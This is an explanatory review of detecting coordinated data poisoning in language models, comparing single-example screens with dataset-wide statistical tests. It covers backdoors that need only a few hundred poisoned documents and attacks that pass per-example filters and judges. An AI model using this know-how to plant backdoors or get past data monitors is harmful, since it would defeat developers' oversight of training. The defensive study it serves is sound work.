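# Detecting coordinated data poisoning: screening single examples versus testing whole datasets

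## Poisoned training data and the two ways of looking for it

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Most of the worry is now about language models, which give attackers more opportunities because their developers collect text from millions of strangers and nobody reads most of it.

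Poisoning is coordinated when many examples serve one goal, often spread across several sources or accounts. A defender can judge each example alone and discard the bad ones, or analyze many examples together in the hope of finding a pattern that no single example shows. Neither approach is obviously better, and much depends on how the data arrived and what the poisoner wanted to achieve.

### Where the data comes from

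Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) across an enormous corpus. In fine-tuning, it learns to behave like an assistant from a much smaller set of worked examples and often from people's ratings of its answers. Outsiders supply text at every stage. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and HuggingFace. It also lists pages from Anthropic's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, text written by other models, and chats from users who allowed their use or sent in feedback. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's help page about personal data adds material from crowd workers.

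In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to poison datasets drawn from the web. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and the page at an address can change after the maintainers have looked at it. Others are snapshots of sites that anyone may edit, and a snapshot can preserve a bad edit that moderators reverse minutes later. Six of the ten datasets in the study now use the team's recommended integrity checks, which detect pages that have changed but not pages that were bad from the start. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned text can also enter through public comment sections.

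Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data more privately, but some accept contributions from a crowd, which is the setting of *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). In a small dataset, one contributor makes up a much larger share.

Detection also depends on the poisoner's goal. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, so someone who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing wrong. A planted belief or preference needs no trigger. The model leans one way whenever the subject comes up, as when Graf and colleagues trained small models to favour one of two competing companies. A third goal is general damage, which makes the model worse at everything.

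General damage is the easiest of these to notice. NIST calls it availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal it, but describes targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a few chosen inputs, as "notoriously challenging to defend against". General damage also requires a lot of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants that drift with model size and training time. If the corpus grows while the amount of poison stays fixed, ε and the damage both fall. A poisoner with a few hundred documents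 is therefore unlikely to spoil a large model this way.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain share of the corpus, something like 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each read about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

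The planted behaviour was simple, with the model meant to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part, the team could measure this directly on a pretrained model without fine-tuning it first. They appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the output rose. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise ended above 200 for models of every size, while 100 documents were too few to implant the backdoor at any size.

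The largest model took no more poisoned documents to compromise than the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and a model with P parameters was trained on 20 × P tokens, so the poisoned share was about 21,000 / P. That is 0.0035% for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. If 250 documents were also enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which nobody has shown, about one token in 24 million would be poisoned.

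Spot checks will probably miss poisoned documents this rare. Suppose the clean documents in the 13B model's corpus were about as long as the poisoned ones, and the corpus therefore held about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of coming across any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Fine-tuning showed much the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages when a trigger appeared, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

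The figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks. The pretraining runs tested gibberish, and a shorter experiment on a 6.9B model tested a switch from English to German, but neither is what a serious attacker would most want. The backdoors also may not last. When the team trained their language-switching models further on German questions with English answers, the backdoor in the 6.9B model nearly vanished, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the one in GPT-3.5-turbo. But that training targeted the behaviour they had planted. A developer who doesn't know what is in the data would find the right correction only by luck, or if routine safety training happened to cover it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that a more complex behaviour can survive clean later training, more strongly in larger models up to 4B parameters,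 though it weakens sharply at very low poison rates.

Anthropic nonetheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. This seems right, but this advantage helps only a defender who has some way of finding 250 poisoned documents.

### One example alone, or many together

Per-example screening means deciding whether to keep an example by looking at that example alone. For instance, a filter might drop a web page because its second half is random characters. Such a filter would presumably have caught many of the documents in the gibberish experiment, though Souly and colleagues left filtering to later work.

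Population-level detection uses statistics computed over many examples to decide whether data has been poisoned. Suppose comments about two rival carmakers usually split about evenly. Then one month 320 new comments appear across unrelated websites, and 300 of them prefer the same firm, each for an ordinary reason such as price or comfort. No single comment is suspicious, but such an uneven split is very unlikely to occur by chance.

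They might still be honest, for example if the other firm had just recalled a faulty model. Honest examples or accounts can be similar because they share a topic, template, source or event. This is called benign coordination, and it is a problem for every method that looks for patterns across a group.

The two approaches differ in the information they use. A method that measures how far each document lies from the average of the corpus is population-level, even though it scores each document separately, because the average comes from all of them. Developers already do some of both. Anthropic reports that it cleaned the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with methods including "deduplication and classification". Deduplication has to compare documents with each other, while a classifier can score them one at a time. The use of these methods does not show how much poison either would catch.

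A near-constant count is harder on some population-level statistics than on others. An average over the whole corpus barely moves when 250 documents join 155 million. A count of exact phrases does better, because 250 appearances of a phrase that nobody else uses remain 250 appearances however much clean text surrounds them. (A bigger corpus does contain more innocent phrases that happen to recur 250 times, so the advantage is smaller than it looks.)

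A source, such as a website, an account, or one contractor's batch, is a unit between the single example and the whole corpus. Checking data by source is useful because poison may be concentrated in particular sources. If 250 documents in a corpus of a million are poisoned, they make up 0.025% of it. If they came from five accounts that posted 100 documents each, they make up half of those accounts' documents, and a reader who sampled ten documents from any one of the accounts would probably notice. If the poisoner instead uses 250 accounts once each, grouping by source no longer helps, because each account's batch is a single example.

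A deeper problem with judging examples alone is that harm is not always a property of the example. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8B model on 5,000 lists of numbers associated with answering in German. None of the lists contained a German word, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the trigger and to none of the prompts that lacked it. The clean lists seem to have supplied a contrast that linked German to the trigger rather than to the task itself, which the poisoned lists alone could not do.

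This differs from the pretraining results, where clean data made almost no difference. Clarke and colleagues also cite cases in which clean data weakens a poison, including an earlier study of human preference data in which a general backdoor failed once the poisoned share fell below about 5%. Clean data can apparently leave a poison unchanged, weaken it, or activate it. The paper's own results come from fine-tuning small models on poison the researchers made themselves, so it is unclear how often clean data would activate a poison in practice. Where it does, a screen that reads the 5,000 lists one at a time finds nothing, and neither does a defender who trains a test model on the whole suspicious batch alone.

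### What a flag is worth

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples or datasets that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples or datasets that it flags. A detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate, so that rate is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate. For this reason, *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a test of content screens for the memory of AI agents, gives both rates equal prominence.

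When poison is rare, most of the documents a filter flags can be clean, even if its true positive rate is high and its false positive rate is low. For example, in a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% flags about 248 poisoned documents and 9,998 clean ones. Only about 2.4% of its flags are correct. In general, if π is the share of documents that are poisoned, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F). For half the flags in this corpus to be correct with the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.025%.

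The same filter gives very different results on other datasets. The table shows its results for a corpus the size of the 13B model's, again assuming documents of equal length, and for the mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples on which *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested several screens.

| Dataset | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
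|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned in 1,000,000 | 248 | 9,998 | 2.4% |
| 250 poisoned in 155 million | 248 | 1.55 million | 0.016% |
| 100 poisoned in 5,140 | 99 | 50 | 66% |

Screening a large corpus can be useful even when few of the flags are correct. A developer who only wants a safe corpus can delete everything the filter flags. This removes 1% of the clean text and leaves two or three poisoned documents, and in the gibberish experiments even 100 were too few for the attack to succeed. A poisoner would have to place about 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter. The low share of correct flags matters much more to someone who has to investigate each flag or who means to accuse somebody.

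The deletion strategy has two weaknesses. The deleted 1% will not be spread evenly across the data, and Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning that filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised people along with the material they target. The more serious weakness is the assumption that deletion removes 99% of the poison. Some poisoned sets are pointwise undetectable, meaning that every example looks ordinary and harmless on its own. A per-example filter may flag poison in such a set no more often than it flags anything else, in which case deleting 1% of the corpus removes about 1% of the poison.

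### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a detector works can mean asking whether a dataset contains poison, which examples are poisoned, or who placed them. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. In the carmaker case, the lopsided count is good evidence that somebody placed comments, but it doesn't show which ones, because some of the 300 probably came from satisfied drivers. A developer might not care which, and could delete all 300 or add text to restore the balance. The count also doesn't show who placed the comments. It could have been the favoured firm, an overeager marketing agency, or a rival hoping to embarrass the firm. To find out, an investigator would want records of when the accounts were created and who controlled them, which the text of the comments doesn't contain.

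The consequences of a false positive also depend on the question. On the second question, a developer usually loses one harmless document out of millions. On the first, the developer may lose a whole dataset or have to delay a training run. On the third, a false positive means accusing an innocent person of sabotage, so a method whose flags are right 2.4% of the time should not be used to answer it.

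## What statistical theory says a group can reveal that one example cannot

Suppose a program gives every document a suspicion score. Clean documents score 0 on average and poisoned ones 0.5, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This is a weak score, because the two distributions overlap by about 80%. If the defender sets a threshold that only 1% of clean documents exceed, the screen catches about 3.4% of poisoned documents.

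Now suppose 1,000 poisoned documents came from one website, and the defender averages their scores. An average of 1,000 clean scores would have a standard deviation of only 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The observed average of about 0.5 is therefore 15.8 standard deviations too high, which chance would essentially never produce, even though each document is no more suspicious on its own than before.

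If the same 1,000 documents are scattered through a corpus of 1,000,000 and the defender averages over the whole corpus, the z-score is only 0.5, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect the poison about 13% of the time. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) derived an upper limit on the power of any test for a small contaminated fraction. They studied whether a model had trained on the questions later used to evaluate it, but the same mathematics applies here. In this example, no test with a 5% false positive rate can detect the poison more than about 34% of the time, whatever statistic it uses.

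If a pool of m documents contains k poisoned ones, and poisoning shifts each one's average score by μ standard deviations, the pool's expected z-score is kμ/√m. Each extra clean document adds noise but no signal, so pooling helps only if the defender selects a pool with enough poisoned documents for its size. When μ is 0.5, 1,000 poisoned documents give a z-score of 5 if mixed with 9,000 clean ones, but only 1.6 if mixed with 99,000. If backdoors need a near-constant number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found, they become harder to detect in the overall average as the corpus grows. With the same score, 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 155 million would give a z-score of about 0.01.

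### Choosing what to pool

A defender who doesn't know which group is poisoned can test many groups and look at the worst one, but if there are enough groups, some will look bad by chance. In *On combinatorial testing problems*, Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2009) studied how much harder this makes detection. They compared averaging everything with scanning a list of candidate groups for the highest total, and calculated how large a shift guarantees that each method works.

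Suppose again that 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents are poisoned, and that the false positive rate and the miss rate must total at most 10%. Averaging the whole corpus is guaranteed to meet this target only if the shift is at least 4.9. If the defender has a list of 1,000 websites with 1,000 documents each, and one of them is entirely poisoned, a shift of 0.27 is enough. With a trillion candidate groups, the figure rises only to 0.39, because the required shift grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. But if the list contains every possible set of 1,000 documents, the guarantee needs a shift of about 4.1, and scanning loses most of its advantage over averaging.

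A defender can therefore try a great many groupings, such as by account, domain, date or shared phrase, provided that the poison fills one of the groups. But if the shift is below about 0.034, Addario-Berry and colleagues' bound implies that the two error rates add up to at least 50% for every test, even if the defender knows exactly which 1,000 documents to examine.

Grouping data by source also limits the damage from poison that nobody identifies. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) studied how accurately one can estimate the frequency of each of several outcomes when a fraction ε of the sources are malicious. If each source supplies k samples, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k, plus a term η for how much honest sources differ from one another. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) note in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from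 Untrusted Batches* that an error of order ε is unavoidable with one sample per source. Batches of 100 would cut this part of the error about tenfold, because a malicious source that strays far from the others becomes visible once it has supplied enough samples.

Larger batches do not reduce η, however. It may be small when the sources are phones reporting which emoji their owners use, but it would be large for websites, which differ enormously from one another. The gain also disappears if the poisoner uses many accounts.

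### Looking for a few high scores

Often the defender has no grouping that isolates the poison. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied what can still be detected without such a grouping. Their subject was scientific testing in general, and one of their examples was detecting a bioweapon early from slightly raised symptoms in a few places.

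Their model has n independent scores. In a clean dataset, every score comes from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a contaminated one, each score comes from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − ε and from N(μ, 1) with probability ε. The defender doesn't know ε, μ or which scores are shifted, and wants only to decide whether ε is zero.

The test they proposed, higher criticism, develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how surprising the number of significant results is. To do this for documents, the defender converts each score to a p-value, the probability that a clean document would score at least as high. For a significance level α, the statistic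 is

HC(α) = √n × (share of p-values at or below α, minus α) / √(α(1 − α)).

For the psychologist, HC is −0.43, which means slightly fewer results were significant than expected by chance. Tukey used a significance level of α = 0.05, but Donoho and Jin calculate HC at every level up to some limit, such as one half, and take the largest value. This way, the defender doesn't have to guess in advance how rare or strong the poison is.

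One of their simulations had a million scores, of which 1,000 were shifted by about 2.04. The average has an expected z-score of only 2.04. Counting the scores above 3.5 works better. A clean dataset would have about 233 of them, and the shifted scores add about 72, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. A cutoff of 2.04, the centre of the shifted scores, gives an excess of only 3.4 standard deviations because more than 20,000 clean scores also exceed it. Even with the 3.5 cutoff, three quarters of the scores above it are clean. In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) ran nearly the same simulation 100 times with and without the shifted scores, and the two sets of HC values were well separated.

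### Detecting poison without being able to find it

To say when detection is possible, Donoho and Jin write the rarity of the signals as ε = n^(−β) and their strength as μ = √(2r log n), with natural logarithms. A larger β means rarer signals and a larger r means stronger ones. They concentrate on β between 1/2 and 1, where there are too few signals to affect the overall average noticeably, and r below 1, where the signals are typically weaker than the highest clean scores. As n grows, detection becomes possible when

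- r > β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this detection boundary, the two error rates of any test add up to nearly 1, about the same as tossing a coin. Above it, the error rates of higher criticism fall towards zero. The mathematician Yuri Ingster had already found the boundary, but the likelihood-ratio test that reaches it requires the values of β and r, whereas higher criticism reaches it without them.

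Picking out the individual signals is harder than detecting that they exist. In *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, Jin and Ke (2014) give the boundary as r = β. Below it, even the best method makes about as many mistakes as there are signals, which is little better than flagging nothing. Above it, a defender can find most of the signals, but finding every one without a false flag requires r > (1 + √(1 − β))².

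For example, with n = 1,000,000 and β = 0.6, there are about 251 poisoned documents. Their presence becomes detectable at r = 0.1, a shift of about 1.66 standard deviations, but no method can reliably pick out individual poisoned documents below r = 0.6, a shift of about 4.07. The table gives the shifts for this corpus and for one as large as the 13B model's corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It also includes a simpler test that uses only the highest score in the corpus.

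| Corpus | Presence detectable by higher criticism | Presence detectable from the highest score | Most poisons identifiable | All poisons identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 poisoned in 1,000,000 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 4.07 | 8.58 |
| 250 poisoned in 155 million | 2.80 | 2.82 | 5.16 | 9.46 |

In the larger corpus, higher criticism has almost no advantage over checking only the most suspicious document. The advantage disappears when β reaches 3/4, or about 32 poisoned documents in a corpus of a million. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed as corpora grow, such pooling becomes less useful, and the defender needs a better score or grouping.

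These values are asymptotic, so they describe the limit as n goes to infinity and are not very accurate when n is a million. At a shift of 1.66, the best cutoff in the smaller corpus gives an expected excess of only about 0.6 standard deviations. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, the critical value for a 5% false positive rate is about 3.3, for a version of the statistic that ignores the very smallest p-values. The shift has to be about 2.5 before the expected excess comes close to that. In a more extreme example from their original paper, the signals are detectable in theory, but the expected excess is still below the asymptotic critical value with 10 billion scores.

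In realistic samples, there is still a gap between detecting poison and identifying the poisoned documents. At a shift of 2.5, the cutoff that minimises total mistakes flags about five of the 251 poisoned documents, along with two or three clean ones. At a shift of 4.07, it flags about half the poisoned documents and 24 clean ones. Between these shifts, a developer could know that the corpus contains poison without being able to locate most of it.

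But a developer who is willing to delete some clean text can remove more poison than the identification boundary suggests. At a shift of 2.5, a filter that removes 1% of the clean documents also removes about 57% of the poisoned ones. Jin and Ke's boundary counts every wrongly flagged document as a mistake, and the 10,000 clean documents removed here far outnumber the 251 poisoned ones in the dataset.

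A similar gap exists in language-model text. Developers can build watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals, into generated text, but if a user edits the text, the signal survives in only some of the words. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that identifying words that still carry the signal, with few false alarms, is strictly harder than establishing that some do. The rules it considers, which judge each position by its own score, cannot classify every word correctly. Watermarks are a favourable case for detection because whoever holds the secret key knows exactly how the scores behave when no watermark is present, whereas nobody has such a key for poison.

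### When nobody knows what clean data looks like

All the calculations so far assume that clean scores have a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. A slight error in these numbers hardly matters in a small sample, but it can matter a lot in a large corpus. If the true clean mean is 0.01, the average score of a million documents has a z-score of 10 with no poison present. The 1,000 scattered documents in the opening example added only 0.5 to that z-score.

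Higher criticism has the same weakness. If the clean standard deviation is 1.02 and the defender assumes 1, the statistic is about 15.6 for a clean corpus of a million examples, far above the critical value of 3.3. An error of half a percent is enough to cause frequent false alarms. More data makes this worse because it averages out random noise but not the error in the assumed standard deviation.

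Geneticists ran into this problem when they began testing thousands of genes at once. The statistician Bradley Efron argued that the textbook distribution, or "theoretical null", often doesn't fit the bulk of the genes, most of which should be unaffected, and proposed estimating the distribution from the data. In *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply to critics, he calls himself an "enthusiastic collector of reasons to distrust the theoretical null distribution". Donoho and Jin followed his advice for a set of leukemia data by rescaling the scores to their own mean and standard deviation. The p-value for the whole dataset was then about 0.00005 when they assumed that the clean scores were normal. When they estimated it by shuffling the data, it was about 0.01, which is 200 times larger but still significant.

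A defender can also estimate the clean distribution from the suspect corpus. This rules out testing the overall average, because the corpus would be compared with its own mean, but the high scores may still stand out. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) showed that a procedure that flags individual items can do as well with an estimated distribution as with the true one if the number of contaminated items among n is well below n/log n, and that no procedure can if the number is well above it. For a million documents, n/log n is about 72,000, so 250 poisoned documents would not spoil the estimate.

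The main theorem, however, assumes that clean scores are normal, with unknown mean and standard deviation. Real suspicion scores could have any shape, and a few hundred unusual but clean examples in the upper tail would look just like poison. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) makes a weaker assumption, that clean scores are symmetric around zero. Its test in effect compares the high scores with the low ones, and in large samples it detects normally distributed signals as well as any test can. But many scores for text are not symmetric. Perplexity, for example, can rise much further above its typical value than it can fall below it.

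The most direct solution is a separate collection of documents known to be clean, but it has to be large. By a formula in Shihab and colleagues, comparing a million suspect documents with 1,000 clean ones gives about as much information as 999 suspect documents would if the clean average were known exactly. The clean documents must also resemble the suspect ones in everything except the poison. In six of the team's own tests, the two collections came from different corpora, and a classifier could tell them apart from the text alone, without using the model under audit. A difference in scores could therefore reflect subject or style rather than poison. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) offers a test with a provable limit on missed poison, but that test also requires some clean data, and the minimum amount is an open question.

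### When documents depend on each other

The z-score of 15.8 for the poisoned website is also valid only if its documents are independent. Honest documents from one website usually aren't, because they share authors, subjects and templates. If the scores of any two documents from the same site have a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice in a sample of pairs, the z-score of the 1,000 poisoned documents drops from 15.8 to 4.8. With a correlation of 0.1, it drops to 1.6, because honest websites would then differ so much in their average scores that a poisoned one would not stand out. This is the simplest form of benign coordination, and collecting more documents from the same site barely helps.

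Dependence affects higher criticism too. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that correlations between close neighbours have little effect, but strong and widespread ones matter. The statistic then behaves as if the data fell into very large blocks and only one member of each block had been kept. If a million documents formed blocks of 1,000, they would count as 1,000 documents.

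A defender who knows the correlations can correct for them, and Donoho and Jin describe a version of higher criticism that even benefits from them. For web text, merging obvious copies before counting would be more realistic. Shihab and colleagues require this for a valid audit, counting near-duplicates and repeated answers to the same question only once.

### When the score misses the poison

Pooling can only amplify a signal that is already present in the scores, however weak. If poisoned and clean documents have the same distribution of scores, μ is zero, and averaging more documents does not help detect the poison. For example, any score based on whether a document contains German would presumably miss the lists of numbers that Clarke and colleagues used to make a model answer in German.

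Some population-level methods can still detect a pointwise undetectable set. For example, a corpus might have a million documents, each containing one of a million equally common phrases. A poisoner picks one phrase at random and puts it in 250 documents. Each of these documents, taken alone, is exactly as probable as a clean one. But by chance a typical phrase appears once and hardly any appears more than about ten times, so a simple count finds the 250.

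Here the group reveals something that is absent from each of its members. Higher criticism would miss it because it uses the heights of the individual scores and assumes they are independent, whereas the only evidence is that the documents match. Detection also depends on what the defender counts. The 300 comments for one carmaker were 15.7 standard deviations above an even split, but only someone who tallied comments by firm would notice.

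### Is a backdoor different from an ordinary feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor cannot be told apart from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about what clean data looks like or what the attacker has done, so no method can detect every backdoor without such assumptions.

To illustrate this with image classifiers, they added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct, and the pictures were at least somewhat realistic. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. But a classifier could learn the same association from a collection in which many cats really did wear hats. An association can also work just like a backdoor when nobody has tampered with the data. ImageNet has a category for tennis balls,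 and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can change the classifier's answer to "tennis ball".

A planted hat differs from an innocent one in who put it there and why, and the picture may contain no evidence of either. Comparing many pictures doesn't solve this problem, just as counting the carmaker comments didn't show who had placed them.

Khaddaj and colleagues rely on examples and argument for this claim. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*: a universal detector, one that works without any information about the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They note that detectors can still work in specific settings, but each must assume something about the adversary, whether or not its designers say so.

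Defences against poisoning rely on different assumptions. Some assume that a trigger is small or has a certain shape, which isn't true of hats used as triggers. Spectral methods look for outliers in a model's internal representations, so they assume that poisoned examples are outliers there. Other defences assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones, which can be false when the poisoned examples have correct labels.

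Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. A working backdoor must be strong at some point, because the model has to go from not responding to the trigger to responding to it. If some natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender has no reason to flag the planted one first. This seems reasonable for someone who wants a robust model, but less so for someone who wants to know whether an attack took place.

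Strength depends on how examples act together, so measuring it requires training many models. In each of eight settings, the team trained 100,000 small classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other. They then searched for sets of images that strongly supported one another and removed the 10% of images that appeared in these sets most often (20% in one setting). Without the defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images containing the trigger. With it, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, but their accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

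In seven of the eight settings, the trigger behaved as the assumption requires. In the other, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and random halves of the data still contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference. The backdoor's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the backdoor worked. The team could detect its effect by training on random 30% subsets instead, but they knew where the poison was and could see that the first measurement had failed.

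## Experiments on reading the content, one example at a time and as a whole dataset

The suspicion scores in the statistical examples were hypothetical. The easiest way for a developer to get real scores is to analyze the text itself. Software can measure how odd a text is or check it for forbidden content, and a language model can assess it. Researchers have tried all of these methods on data they had poisoned themselves, sometimes scoring each example alone and sometimes judging the dataset as a whole.

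### How surprising a text is

A perplexity filter uses a trusted language model to measure how predictable each text is. If the model assigns the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 20 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score very high.

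The developer then needs a threshold above which a sentence's score counts as suspicious. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for models that process Hindi, uses the 95th percentile of scores on a clean validation set. With a single language model, this fixes the false positive rate at about 5%, as long as new clean text resembles the validation set. False positives would probably be most common in dialect, poetry and languages that were rare in the model's training data.

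Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a few strange tokens raise it less in a long text. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 20 apart from three strange tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Those three raise the perplexity to about 72 if the text is 20 tokens long, but only to about 21 if it is 500 tokens long, which nobody would notice. Some filters therefore examine single words and delete a word if the sentence becomes much less surprising without it.

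Perplexity filters are suited to poison that reads badly, such as gibberish, and don't help if every sentence is fluent. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting examples at random. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the poisoned examples had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones.

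### Unusual examples and forbidden content

An anomaly detector learns what normal text looks like from a collection of examples, then scores each example by how poorly it fits. This counts as per-example screening only if the collection is separate from the suspect data. Either way, the detector looks for unusual text, so it tends to flag clean examples on rare subjects and miss poisoned ones on common subjects.

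A content classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of several forbidden categories, such as violence. It is fast and inexpensive to run, but it misses problems outside those categories. A language model used as a judge is more flexible, since the developer can describe in ordinary language what to look for. It may catch a wrong answer or a peculiar instruction that no category covers. But a judge that reads one example at a time cannot detect that 300 other examples contain the same oddity.

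*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* compared three anomaly detectors and a judge on 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign pairs of mathematics questions and answers. Of the detectors, CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about words and sequences, and SIK converts numerical representations of texts into sparse features. The researchers removed duplicates and set each detector to flag the most anomalous 2% of what remained. They ran the detectors on the instructions, the responses, and both together. The judge rated each pair on criteria including safety, privacy and whether the response answered the question.

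| Method | Text examined | Poisoned examples flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Response | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD | Instruction and response | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE | Instruction | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Response | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Judge | Instruction and response | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The other five combinations of detector and text found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would catch about 2% of the poison, so SIK did no better than chance even in its best setting. The judge's rates imply that it flagged roughly 235 examples, about four of them poisoned, which is slightly worse than chance. Only CVDD was clearly useful, though it missed most of the poison.

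The 40% of poisoned instructions that DATE caught is misleading. It flagged about 100 instructions, of which about 2%, or two, were poisoned. If those two were 40% of the poisoned instructions, only five distinct ones can have remained after the researchers removed duplicates. The 100 poisoned examples must therefore have repeated the same few instructions about 20 times each, while the same arithmetic implies that nearly all the clean instructions were distinct. Counting repeated instructions would probably have exposed the poisoned ones. Removing duplicates is a sensible step before training, but doing it before screening removed the best evidence in the dataset.

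### When every example passes

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, defined pointwise undetectable attacks for fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains a model on it. In such an attack, every training example and every later exchange with the finished model must be benign and unsuspicious on its own. An exchange is benign if both the user and the model follow the provider's usage policies. It is unsuspicious if the model, before fine-tuning, would have been reasonably likely to write the same reply. For poison in a pretraining corpus, where the attacker may never use the model, only the requirement on training examples matters.

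These two conditions correspond closely to a content classifier and a perplexity filter, so an attack that satisfies the definition evades both more or less automatically. Davies and colleagues found that monitors that judge samples one at a time are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent misuse of fine-tuning services.

One monitor may flag a dataset that another misses. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in five harmful fine-tuning sets, while stronger language-model judges reliably flagged three of them. A dataset is therefore undetectable only relative to some class of monitors, and one that was undetectable in 2025 may be detectable now.

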